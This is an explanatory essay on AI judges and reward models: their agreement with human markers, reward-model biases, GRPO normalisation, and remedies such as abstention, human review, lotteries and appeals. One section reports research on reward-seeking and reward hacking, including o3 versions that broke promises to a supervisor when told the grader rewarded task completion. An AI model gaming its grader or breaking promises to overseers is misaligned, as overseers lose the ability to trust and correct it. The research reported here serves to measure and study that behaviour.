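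### Could an AI judge replace one human marker?

Human markers also disagree, so a fair test is whether the AI judge differs from them more than they differ from one another. In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) ran this test on German law exercises. Three reviewers graded each of 45 solutions out of 100 without knowing who or what had written it. An AI judge, GPT-5.4-mini, graded the same solutions using the same rubric.

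On average, the judge's grade was only 0.01 points below the reviewers' average, but on a single solution it was typically 10.8 points away. The pass mark is 50, so an error of that size could turn a clear pass into a fail.

The highest and lowest human grades for the same solution were 23.9 points apart on average. This can't be compared directly with the AI judge's 10.8, which is a distance from an average rather than between two extremes. If the grades roughly follow a bell curve, a gap of 23.9 among three reviewers means each reviewer is typically about 14 points from the average of the other two. By that rough comparison, the AI judge was at least as close to the reviewers as they were to one another.

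Nagl and colleagues also used a stricter test, which compares the AI judge with each of the five reviewers in turn. The judge succeeds against a reviewer if it matches the other reviewers' grades at least as well as that reviewer does, with some allowance in the judge's favour. It passes if it succeeds against at least half of the reviewers. On solutions written by people, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 each succeeded against three of the five and passed, while four other AI judges failed.

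The results were worse for solutions written by language models. Judged against the grades given by the person who had set the exercise, GPT-5.4-mini again did as well as three of the five reviewers on human work, but it matched none of them on the models' work. This matters because the benchmark's main purpose is to grade language models. However, the sample was very small, with each reviewer having graded between 7 and 21 solutions. The uncertainty range for the three-out-of-five result runs from 15% to 95%, so the test can't establish that either of the successful judges is a safe replacement.

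The ranking of the 12 AI systems was much more stable. The rankings from the five other judges, including those that had failed the replacement test, correlated with GPT-5.4-mini's at 0.92 to 0.97.

### Judging research proposals

Agreement is much lower when there is no reference solution. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten researchers, four per question, scored the proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

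Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which proposal was better 53% of the time, barely above chance. After the discussions, they agreed 68% of the time, counting only cases where a researcher felt strongly confident. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores supported the confident researcher's preference in 77% of these pairs, and in 83% of the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals.

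The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the preferences 60% of the time, and the worst matched them about 41% of the time. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so nearly all the models were indistinguishable from guessing. These included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, although both were among the leaders on general tests of how well models carry out tasks on their own. Reversing the order of the proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points.

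The comparison with 77% is limited to pairs that Baig and colleagues chose because a researcher had found them clear. Two researchers might well disagree on an ordinary pair. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong also calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the models had used little text to reason and could not search the web.

Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different research questions. Its overall score implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18, in which both proposals answered the same question. The models tended to favour the proposal that answered the question more directly, although they and the researchers had instructions in the rubric not to concentrate on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, the models' accuracy on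 those 18 pairs rose by 17 points. Some of the failure therefore came from applying the wrong criterion, which may be easier to fix than an inability to recognise good research.

If a judge's errors were random, even 60% accuracy would be enough to compare two systems that write research proposals. In the example where A's proposal is better 60% of the time, such a judge would pick A's 52% of the time, and about 8,000 comparisons would identify A as the better system as reliably as 2,000 did before. But a laboratory using this judge to choose between two proposals would still fund the worse one 40% of the time. And because the models' errors are not random, a system could also win the ranking merely by answering the question more directly, however many comparisons the laboratory ran.

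## What goes wrong when a model is trained on a reward that is right only on average?

An AI judge that makes random errors can still rank two systems correctly, because the systems stay the same while it scores them. In training, however, every score changes the model that wrote the answer. If a reward model scores some kind of answer slightly too high, the language model learns to write more of them, so an error that was rare at the start can become common.

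### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

A developer shows people two answers to the same prompt and records which one they prefer. The reward model, usually a language model adapted to produce a single number, gives each answer a score *u*. The developer adjusts it until the scores predict people's choices as well as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = e<sup>u(A)</sup> / (e<sup>u(A)</sup> + e<sup>u(B)</sup>)

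The predicted chance that a person prefers A depends only on the gap between the two scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A scores 1 point higher, and 95% when A scores 3 points higher. If 60% of people prefer A, the best-fitting gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

This reward model is perfectly calibrated for the pair, but a language model that maximises the score gives everyone A, so the 40% who prefer the other answer never get it. Mixing the answers at random in a 60–40 split, which is probability matching again, would give only 52% of users the one they prefer. Without information about who is asking, no policy does better than always giving A.

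Developers usually soften this effect by adding a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If the original model was equally likely to give either answer and the penalty has weight β, the trained model gives A with odds of 1.5<sup>1/β</sup> to 1. With β at 1, it gives A 60% of the time, but with β at 0.1 it does so 98% of the time, even though only a modest majority of raters preferred A.

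### What the averaging computes

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's data. In its hypothetical example, an assistant helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. After training on their feedback, the assistant mentions the grant less often, which slightly helps most users but badly hurts the students who need the grant.

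A comparison records which answer someone prefers but not how much it matters to them. Suppose that when the assistant mentions the grant, 80% of users lose one point of benefit and the other 20%, the low-income students, gain 20 points. The average gain is 3.2 points, so the assistant should mention it. But the reward gap is ln(0.2/0.8), or −1.39, and it would be the same if the low-income students gained 2,000 points. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons alone.

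They also proved what the standard method does compute. It ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that averages an answer's chance of beating each of the others. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A:

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
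| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest score although 60% of raters prefer A to it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes a known weakness of the Borda count: it can fail to choose an option that beats every other one head-to-head. B may be a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But if the developer had left out C, which nobody ranks first, A would have won. The reward for A and B is therefore partly arbitrary, because it depends on which other answers happened to be in the data.

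Raters can also gain by lying. If the 60% said they liked B least, B's average would fall to 40% and A would come first.

Averaging does no harm when raters differ only by random noise that affects every answer the same way. For example, if tired raters sometimes click the wrong button, the reward model should still rank answers by their average benefit. The Pell Grant case is different because a particular group cares strongly about a particular answer.

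### Modelling the disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed giving each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. They tested this on data in which half the comparisons asked which answer was more helpful and the other half asked which was less harmful, without telling the reward model which was which. They then tried it on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. These are the results for the standard method and for two ways of using the range:

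| Method | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Picks the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| One score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, using the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, using the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from judging each answer by the low end of its range, which penalises answers that some raters strongly disliked. Learning the range did not help by itself. Using the low end reduced accuracy on ordinary prompts by two percentage points, and it could hurt minorities in other cases. Information about the Pell Grant would probably score lower again, because most users would rather not see it and a cautious score gives weight to their dislike.

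The alternative is to learn what each user wants, as *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* recommends. Even a few earlier choices by each user can help a lot. The 68% repeat rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* would result if each choice reflected a stable taste 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). On that assumption, if 60% of users prefer answers like A, a model that follows one earlier choice by each user will suit 80% of all users, compared with 60% if it gave everyone answers like A. Following the majority of three earlier choices will suit about 90%.

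However, those choices have to concern the same taste. Someone's preference for short answers reveals little about whether they want to hear about financial aid, and a new user has made no choices. Developers need less data from each person if they fit a reward model to each group, but then they have to decide which of a user's groups to use. They also need to know who belongs to which group, and students may not want to tell a chatbot their family's income. Multicalibration has the same limitation, because a developer can't check the scores for low-income students without knowing which students have low incomes.

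### Choosing the answer with the highest score

Even when everyone wants the same thing, choosing the highest-scoring answer creates a bias. Suppose a model writes 16 equally good answers, and the reward model scores each with a random error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1. The scores are right on average, but the highest of the 16 errors averages about 1.8, so the top answer is overrated by that much on average. The average is 1.0 with 4 answers and 2.3 with 64, so generating more answers raises the top score without making the chosen answer any better.

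Selection still helps if the answers differ in quality. If true quality also has a standard deviation of 1, the winner of 16 scores 2.5 on average, half from quality and half from error. Choosing it gains 1.25 over picking at random, while a perfect judge would gain 1.77. A developer can halve the scores to remove the overrating, as with exam marks that have a reliability of 0.5, but the same answer still wins.

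Selection is more harmful when the reward model is less reliable about some answers than others. Suppose it scores 16 equally good answers, eight familiar and eight unusual. Its errors average zero for both kinds, but their standard deviation is 0.5 for the familiar answers and 2 for the unusual ones. An unusual answer will get the highest score well over nine times in ten.

Training works like repeated selection, except that the model can learn only from errors that recur. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues argue in *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) that reward models make many such errors because they give different scores to equally good answers. When they asked for "a winner at Wimbledon 2019", a reward model from Skywork gave Novak Djokovic, the men's singles champion, −1.3. It gave Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, −19.3, slightly below the −18.8 it gave Jack Sock, a wrong answer.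 When gaps of up to 3 points count as ties, this reward model put right answers above wrong ones in 83% of pairs, but it treated only 25% of pairs of right answers as equal.

The usual benchmarks hardly measure this fault, because they mostly test whether a reward model scores a better answer above a worse one. The best reward models do so 94% of the time on one popular benchmark and 84% on its successor. Only a sixteenth of the successor's score comes from a test of equally good answers.

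Viswanathan and colleagues trained a model with a reward for following instructions and a smaller reward for an irrelevant stylistic feature. The model greatly overdid that feature and became worse at following instructions.

One remedy is to sort the scores into a few levels and give equal rewards within each. This method runs the reward model several times with random parts of it switched off and uses the variation in its scores to decide which answers to group together. On tests of instruction-following and mathematics, training on the grouped scores was never significantly worse than training on the original ones and was often much better. But the method is unlikely to detect an error that the reward model makes in every run, because such an error causes no variation.

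### Reward models that agree overall

Reward models with similar benchmark scores can differ a great deal on single answers. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten of the highest-ranked open reward models score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or part of a word, and each model scored about 128,000 or 256,000 of them. The rankings differed starkly, even between models from the same developer. The models also tended to overrate common tokens, and they gave low scores to the names of some identity groups, possibly as a side effect of training against harmful answers.

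*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found something similar with ordinary open-ended questions, which are a more realistic test than one-word answers because people mostly use reward models on whole paragraphs. Reward models matched human ratings less well when the answers were of similar quality or when the raters disagreed. As a language model improves, more of its answers to a prompt will be about equally good, so training will rely more on comparisons that reward models handle less well.

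A reward model's accuracy on a benchmark can therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy in training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that training applies the reward model only to answers from the model being trained, which may be quite different from those in the benchmark. The trained model's answers also change during training, partly in response to the reward model's errors.

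Some developers train several reward models and measure how much their scores differ. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reduces the computation needed by using the same underlying language model for ten reward models and training only a small final layer for each. This can reveal some uncertain scores, but all ten reward models are likely to share any error that comes from the underlying model.

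### Scoring answers against each other

A popular training method makes small errors matter more. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) in 2024. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and the method scores each answer relative to the others:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Dividing by the standard deviation puts all groups on the same scale, whether their rewards differ a lot or a little:

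| Rewards for four answers | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 1.00, 0.50, 0.50, 0.00 | +1.4, 0, 0, −1.4 |
| 0.91, 0.90, 0.90, 0.89 | +1.4, 0, 0, −1.4 |
| 1.00, 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 0.91, 0.91, 0.90, 0.90 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |

In the third row, two answers might be right and two wrong. In the last row, all four might be equally good, with the reward model giving an extra 0.01 to the two that sound more confident. Training pushes the model as hard towards a confident tone as towards right answers.

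*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested this with a Bradley–Terry reward model. Leaving out the division made the trained model's answers better and more varied. The division made little difference when rewards had no noise, such as when a program checks the answer to a math problem, because all the variation in rewards then comes from real differences between answers.

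The division also makes random errors more harmful, even though they push in no particular direction. *RAGEN-2* (2026) calculates that the minimum noise in an update is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. If the standard deviation of the rewards for a prompt falls to a tenth of its value and nothing else changes, the minimum noise rises a hundredfold.

The division can even teach a model to be badly calibrated. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and a model makes two forecasts, 80% and 90%. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened. If the event happens, the 90% forecast earns 0.12 more, and if it doesn't, it earns 0.69 less. On average it does worse:

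0.8 × 0.12 − 0.2 × 0.69 = −0.04

But with two answers, the division turns any gap between their rewards into +1 and −1. The 90% forecast then gets +1 in 80% of cases and −1 in the rest, for an average of +0.6, so training favours the overconfident forecast. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found this in theory and in experiments, where models trained with the division became overconfident and those trained without it stayed calibrated.

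When every attempt at a task fails, all the attempts get the same main reward, so even small extra rewards can entirely determine their advantages. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes how training of this kind collapsed when AI agents received a small additional reward for prediction at each step. Capping the extra reward does not prevent this, because the division can magnify even a tiny amount.

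### Fixes and current practice

The simplest fix is to subtract the group average without dividing by the standard deviation, as a variant called Dr. GRPO does. The extra 0.01 for a confident tone then pushes the model a hundredth as hard as a right answer does. DAPO, another variant, discards groups in which every answer has the same reward. That would not help with rewards of 0.91 and 0.90 unless they were first rounded to one decimal place, which would make them equal. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) treats all three methods as different ways of handling the standard deviation.

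Some distortion remains even without the division. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that comparing answers within a group underrates correct answers to very hard prompts and overrates them on very easy ones. If a model gets a prompt right 5% of the time, a correct answer is 0.95 above the model's true average. In a group of eight answers, its advantage before any division is only about 0.83, because the correct answer raises the group average it is compared with. If the model gets a prompt right 95% of the time, a correct answer is 0.05 above the true average, but its advantage within the group is about 0.15, because groups with eight correct answers provide no training signal and are excluded.

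*Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) lists other methods, which reward intermediate steps, choose prompts by difficulty or by how much their rewards vary, or keep a model's answers diverse. But according to *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), published in November, many implementations still divide by the standard deviation by default, which gives extra weight to prompts that the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong.

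### Learning to please the grader

So far the model has learned particular errors, such as favoring confident answers. It could instead learn to predict what the grader will reward in each case. Suppose a grader judges 95% of cases correctly. A model that always does what its developer intended gets the reward 95% of the time, while a model that always predicts the grader's judgment and acts on it gets the reward every time. Nobody can tell the two models apart by their behavior in the 95% of cases where the grader is right.

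Reward-seeking is different from reward hacking, which is getting a high reward through behaviour that the designers didn't intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a model that could cheat on a programming task but decides not to because a grader would probably notice. That model is reward-seeking but not reward hacking. A model can also learn a bad habit without thinking about a grader. In the setting of *Honesty Is a Race*, a model can bluff for a guaranteed reward or attempt a genuine refutation that may fail. If a bluff earns 0.6 and a successful refutation earns 1, but only half of attempted refutations succeed, training favours the bluff.

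*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a way to tell reward-seeking from good behaviour. The researchers wrote two sets of false documents about how OpenAI trains its models. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that prefers honesty. The other described a grader that rewards honesty and a leadership that prefers finishing the task. They trained one copy of a model on each set and compared how the copies behaved. A model that follows its developer's wishes should be more honest after training on the first set, while a reward-seeking model should be more honest after training on the second.

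They applied this to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although breaking the promise would let it finish the task. These are the shares of runs in which it broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents said the grader rewards honesty |
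|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless coding-style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, so the result should be less likely to reflect something specific to honesty. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 followed the grader's supposed preference more strongly when it conflicted with the preferences of users or OpenAI's leadership, or with EU law. When the documents described a conflict between two of those other three instead, the results changed much less during training. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

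The method was checked on models trained to please a known party, to see whether it could identify that party. It mostly worked, but the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four tests. The original model had also leaned that way, so the training may have been too weak to reverse it.

Training on automatic rewards may not always make a model seek reward. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the finding on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and found no effect. The project was small and tested only one model.

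Whether a model learns to work out what the grader rewards may depend on how varied its training is. A habit such as writing long answers raises reward only with graders that favour long answers, whereas working out what the grader rewards helps almost everywhere. In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues published a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, described in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, including reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* had reached a similar conclusion with a toy model.

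Other studies support the idea that traits spread if they correlate with reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) rewarded a model only for correct answers to mathematics problems. The paper tracked patterns of activity inside the model that the reward did not measure, and found that a pattern's correlation with reward at the start was associated with whether it later grew or shrank. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) predicts the spread of a behaviour from how common it is before training on the reward and how much more reward it earns than the alternatives in its group. By its formula, a behaviour found in 10% of answers spreads ten times as fast as one found in 1% with the same average advantage.

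### When errors cancel

Average accuracy is enough when the reward model's errors are unrelated to any feature of the answers that the language model could learn. If a judge reverses 30% of its verdicts at random, the average training signal still points in the right direction, at 40% of its full strength (0.7 − 0.3), so the model learns the right behavior more slowly.

A small consistent error behaves differently. Suppose each update includes a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a constant error of 0.01 in favour of long answers. Random errors partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of the number of updates:

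| Updates | Typical total of the random errors | Total of the constant error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 100 |

At first the constant error is hard to notice, but by the end it is ten times larger than the random ones.

Errors in human labels may be random or systematic. In *Whose Gold?*, the majority of experts and the majority of crowdworkers chose opposite winners in 9.2% of comparisons. The two groups disagreed about as often when one model was much better than the other as when the models were close, so the disagreement did not come mainly from close calls. Training on the crowdworkers' choices would do little harm if they were just clicking carelessly. But if they were more easily impressed by confident mistakes, a model trained on their choices would learn to make such mistakes, even though both groups ranked the six existing models identically.

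An overall accuracy score does not show which kind of error a judge makes. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compared AI judges that check whether sources support the claims in a research report. Judges with similar overall scores passed bad citations and rejected good ones at substantially different rates. A model trained with a lenient judge could learn that bad citations are acceptable, while one trained with a strict judge could learn to leave out claims it had good sources for.

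## How should designers trade group calibration against individual accuracy?

The right balance depends on how the verdicts will be used. A company comparing two models mainly needs a correct average. An exam board or a bank has to be able to defend each result, because each student or borrower gets only one. A developer training a model needs scores that stay accurate once the model starts to write whatever scores highest.

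| Use | What to measure | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating a rate or comparing systems | The judge's average error for each system, on a random sample with human verdicts | The corrected result, with a margin of error that counts each case once, however many judges voted on it |
| Allocating a place, a penalty or a grade | The error rate for single cases, especially near the cut-off, and how often equally good models disagree | How likely the result is to be wrong, what evidence about the person supports it, and how to contest it |
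| Training a model | Accuracy on pairs where the worse answer looks better, and human ratings of the model's new answers | Whether human ratings rose along with the reward |

Standard tests are a poor guide to how well scores will hold up in training. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao et al., 2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with Jev, a cheap AI judge that returns only a verdict and a probability for each permitted answer. On a popular benchmark, both picked the better answer in 92.5% of pairs. On harder pairs, in which the worse answer was written more elaborately, GPT-6 Astra was right 90.1% of the time and Jev 76.6%. A reward model from Skywork scored 94.0% on the popular benchmark but 70.6% on the harder pairs. A language model trained on the reward model's scores could easily learn to write elaborately instead of correctly.

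A designer who needs both a correct total and good individual verdicts can often publish them separately. In the earlier example of systems A and B, the company could have reported the corrected total and left the individual verdicts unchanged. The conflict is unavoidable only when the results use up something limited, such as places on a medical course. Grades are an intermediate case, because an exam board can award another A grade without using anything up, but universities learn less from an A grade if many more students have one.

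### Gathering more evidence about the person

Only better evidence reduces the uncertainty about a person. The other remedies just manage that uncertainty, unless a reviewer or an appeal brings in new evidence.

If a student completes *k* pieces of work with unrelated errors, each with a reliability of *r*, the reliability of their average is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If *r* is 0.5, two pieces have a reliability of 0.67 and three have 0.75. On the scale used earlier, where true abilities have a variance of 1, going from one piece to three halves the smallest possible squared error, from 0.50 to 0.25. It also makes group targets much less harmful, because the extra error from stretching the estimates to match the true distribution falls from 0.09 to 0.02.

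Three essays marked by the same harsh teacher are worth much less than three whose marking errors are unrelated. More records of the same kind may not help either. In *Grade expectations*, Wyness, Macmillan and colleagues (2022) used machine learning to predict students' grades from their earlier results. The predictions were better than teachers' but still had substantial errors, and they were too low for high-achieving state school pupils.

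The AI judge in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) can search the web when it is unsure whether an answer is factually correct. If it is still unsure after the search, it passes the case to a person.

### Abstaining when retrained models disagree

A designer can find arbitrary verdicts by training the same kind of model many times. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, trained models on different random samples of the same data and calculated how likely two of them were to agree about a person. If *B*<sub>0</sub> of *B* models predict no and *B*<sub>1</sub> predict yes, this self-consistency is

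1 − 2B<sub>0</sub>B<sub>1</sub> / (B(B − 1))

With 101 models, self-consistency is 1 if they all agree and about 0.5 if they split 51 to 50. The system gives a verdict only when self-consistency reaches a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, at least 87 of the 101 models must agree.

On census data used to predict whether people have high incomes, single models were wrong about 17% of the time. When the system could abstain, its error rate was about 8% on the people it judged. The error rate would have been close to 40% on those it set aside, so most of the predictions it withheld had little value. Single models also missed more high earners among men than among women, and with abstention this gap narrowed from 6.3 percentage points to 4.1 without any fairness adjustment. On mortgage data, however, a similar gap between ethnic groups widened slightly, from 0.7 points to 1.1.

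When the system abstains, somebody still has to decide the case. With one common type of model, it would have abstained on almost half the defendants in data from COMPAS, the risk program in the Loomis case. Averaging batches of models before checking whether they agree reduces the number of abstentions, but on the income data it raised the error rate among the people judged from 8% to 14%. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that the method also can't detect a mistake that all 101 models make.

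### Sending uncertain cases to people

Suppose an AI judge gives 10,000 verdicts, 1,000 of them wrong, and there is enough money for people to review 2,000. The 2,000 verdicts about which the judge is least certain contain 600 of the errors. If the reviewers get 5% of cases wrong, whatever the judge decided, the number of errors left is

(1,000 − 600) + 0.05 × 2,000 = 500

Reviewing 2,000 verdicts at random would find only 200 errors and leave 900, so most of the benefit depends on the judge being less certain when it is wrong. The benefit also depends on how accurate the reviewers are. The table includes reviewers who are wrong 25% of the time, roughly how often A-level grades differ from the senior examiner's.

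| Errors among the 2,000 reviewed verdicts | Errors left if reviewers are wrong 5% of the time | Errors left if reviewers are wrong 25% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 500 | 900 |
| 320 | 780 | 1,180 |
| 200 (random choice) | 900 | 1,300 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,400 |

The plan fails when the judge is confidently wrong. On a benchmark of difficult questions, Li and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro was at least 90% confident in 68% of its wrong verdicts. If people reviewed only verdicts below 90% confidence, they would never see 680 of every 1,000 errors. Even if they saw the other 320, 780 errors would remain, as in the second row. GPT-6 was right far more often than Jev, but it was that confident in 25% of its wrong verdicts, compared with 12% for Jev, so a more accurate judge isn't necessarily better at identifying its own mistakes.

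Jev checked 200 general answers for invented facts without a reference text. It judged 53.5% of them correctly, but its average confidence was 91%, and it was no less confident when it was wrong. Choosing its least certain verdicts would therefore be no better for finding errors than choosing at random. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) tested treating GPT-4's stated confidence as accurate, with a target of 85% agreement with people. On two of the four datasets, no run reached the target.

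A designer can detect this problem by having people check a random sample of the confident verdicts too. In the first row of the table, 400 of the 8,000 unreviewed verdicts are wrong, so a sample of 200 should contain about 10 errors. In the last row, 900 are wrong, so the sample should contain about 22. Checking the sample corrects very few errors, but it shows whether the judge's confidence predicts its accuracy.

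Changing the order of the answers can also expose confident errors. In one comparison of chatbot answers, every judge on Ba and colleagues' panel chose the wrong answer. The researchers' risk score still flagged the verdict for review because the judges' preferences were extremely sensitive to the order.

A second AI judge costs less than a person but may repeat the first one's mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) looked at Jev's most confident errors and found that 96% of the verdicts from three inexpensive language models gave the same wrong answer. If the errors had been independent, about 50% would have. Passing Jev's uncertain cases to these models improved on the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even with the confidence threshold chosen in hindsight.

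Li and colleagues had more success with a much stronger second judge. They sent 31% of 1,610 pairs from Jev to GPT-6. The combination cost 41% as much as GPT-6 alone and was 0.9 points more accurate. This is a good way to save money, but it doesn't fix most of GPT-6's own errors.

### Do human reviewers just follow the score?

Human review is a weak safeguard if reviewers just accept the model's output. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested whether they do in real admissions at a highly selective American university in 2021–22. They trained two models to predict whether the university would admit an applicant, one on a single year of past decisions and the other on two years. The models were about equally accurate, but they gave different scores, on a 1–10 scale, to 73.2% of the 19,545 applications. Admissions officers saw one of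 the two scores, chosen at random, and didn't know which model it came from.

Among the 14,305 applications on which the models disagreed, the university admitted about 4.4% of those shown with the higher score and 4.0% of those shown with the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points was not statistically significant. It also did not grow consistently as the gap between the two scores widened, which it should have if officers were following the scores.

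The experiment rules out an effect of more than about one percentage point. A one-point gain would still make an applicant with a 4% chance of admission a quarter more likely to get in. The result is therefore good evidence that officers did not follow the scores mechanically, but weaker evidence that the choice of model made no difference to anyone.

It also doesn't show that the officers' decisions were right, or that two officers would have made the same ones. They may have paid little attention to the score, or used it but discounted small differences. They were experienced, they read essays and recommendation letters, and no score automatically admitted or rejected anyone. A clerk with only the score and two minutes per case might behave very differently.

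Lee and colleagues warn against taking their result as general support for human review, and the earlier research they cite is mixed. Child welfare workers in Pennsylvania who used their own judgment alongside a risk score reduced a racial gap in the cases they took up from 20% to 9%. In Kentucky, however, judges overrode bail recommendations to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants.

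### Lotteries among near-equal candidates

When more people deserve a place than can have one, the order of candidates near the cut-off may be mostly noise. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) argue in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* that a lottery is then often fairer than the ranking. They draw on the philosopher John Broome, who held that people can have claims to a scarce good and that a slightly stronger claim should not completely override a weaker one. Suppose one patient has a 51% chance of surviving with a donated kidney and another has 49%. If the hospital always chooses the first, the second has no chance of getting the kidney. Broome would hold a lottery weighted by the strength of their claims.

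This lottery lowers the expected survival rate by about one percentage point when the weights are 51 and 49. The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that weighted lotteries can be very unfair when claims differ greatly, for instance if the chances were 99% and 1%. The average loss is also about one point in that case, but it comes entirely from the rare draw in which the kidney goes to the patient with the 1% chance.

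Jain and colleagues therefore suggest limiting the lottery to people near the cut-off. With 400 applicants for 100 places, the top 50 could get places outright and the next 100 could draw lots for the remaining 50. They tested this on Swiss records, using models that predicted who would stay unemployed for at least a year. Among the quarter of people with the highest predictions, whom a support programme might select, about 63% did stay unemployed that long. Selecting people by partial lottery instead lowered this share by 0.8 percentage points.

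They also tried giving places outright to people whom all 11 retrained models selected, and holding a lottery among those whom only some selected. The loss was 0.2 points with two types of model and 1.4 points with a third.

Lotteries help most when several organisations judge the same people. In simulations with more than two decision-makers, the share of people rejected by all of them fell by more than 20% when the decision-makers gave up about 2% of the expected benefit.

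A lottery doesn't make any judgment more accurate, and it is only fair where people are competing for something. Jain and colleagues exclude criminal trials, because one defendant's guilt doesn't depend on whether others are guilty. Grades are similar. The official who tossed a coin to fail one of ten identical students didn't need to fail any of them. A university with one place left and two equally good applicants has a much better reason to toss a coin, because it can't admit both.

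### Reporting ranges

A designer can also avoid false precision by reporting a range. In CEM's *How do we make predictions of future exam outcomes?*, for example, students with a test score of 106 have a predicted GCSE mathematics grade of 6.0. This is their average grade, but some got a 7, 8 or 9, and others got anything from 1 to 5. The same data can provide the probability of each grade.

A range of grades is more often right than a single grade, but less useful. In Ofqual's test on 2019 data, a range of one grade either side would have been right for 95.5% of A-level physics students, compared with 58.5% for a single grade. But a university that had asked for an A would still have to accept or reject someone whose certificate read "A* to B". The range leaves that decision to the university, which might make it better than the exam board would because it can also read the application.

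### Appeals on the merits

In an appeal on the merits, a reviewer checks whether the result is right for the person, while a procedural appeal covers only whether somebody followed the rules. A merits appeal uses information that no model has, because people often know when a result doesn't fit their work. To make one, they need to know the reasons for the result, and the reviewer needs some work to examine.

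Appeals can improve individual accuracy while moving the group further from its target. Suppose the 500 errors left after human review consist of 250 people who wrongly failed and 250 who wrongly passed. Of those who wrongly failed, 150 appeal and 135 win. Another 1,000 people who deserved to fail also appeal, and 50 of them win by mistake. The number of errors falls to

500 − 135 + 50 = 415

But the number of passes rises by 185, because nobody appeals against a pass. A regulator who insisted on the old pass rate would have to fail 185 other people, which could easily undo the appeals' gains. Appeals also favour people who have the confidence, money or school support to appeal, so a designer should not rely on appeals to find most of the errors.

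### What Ofqual could have done in 2020

Ofqual had teacher grades, rankings, schools' records and most students' earlier exam results. Schools also had mock results and some coursework, which the Royal Statistical Society had wanted Ofqual to collect. Mocks were inconsistent between schools, but they could have helped identify which grades needed review.

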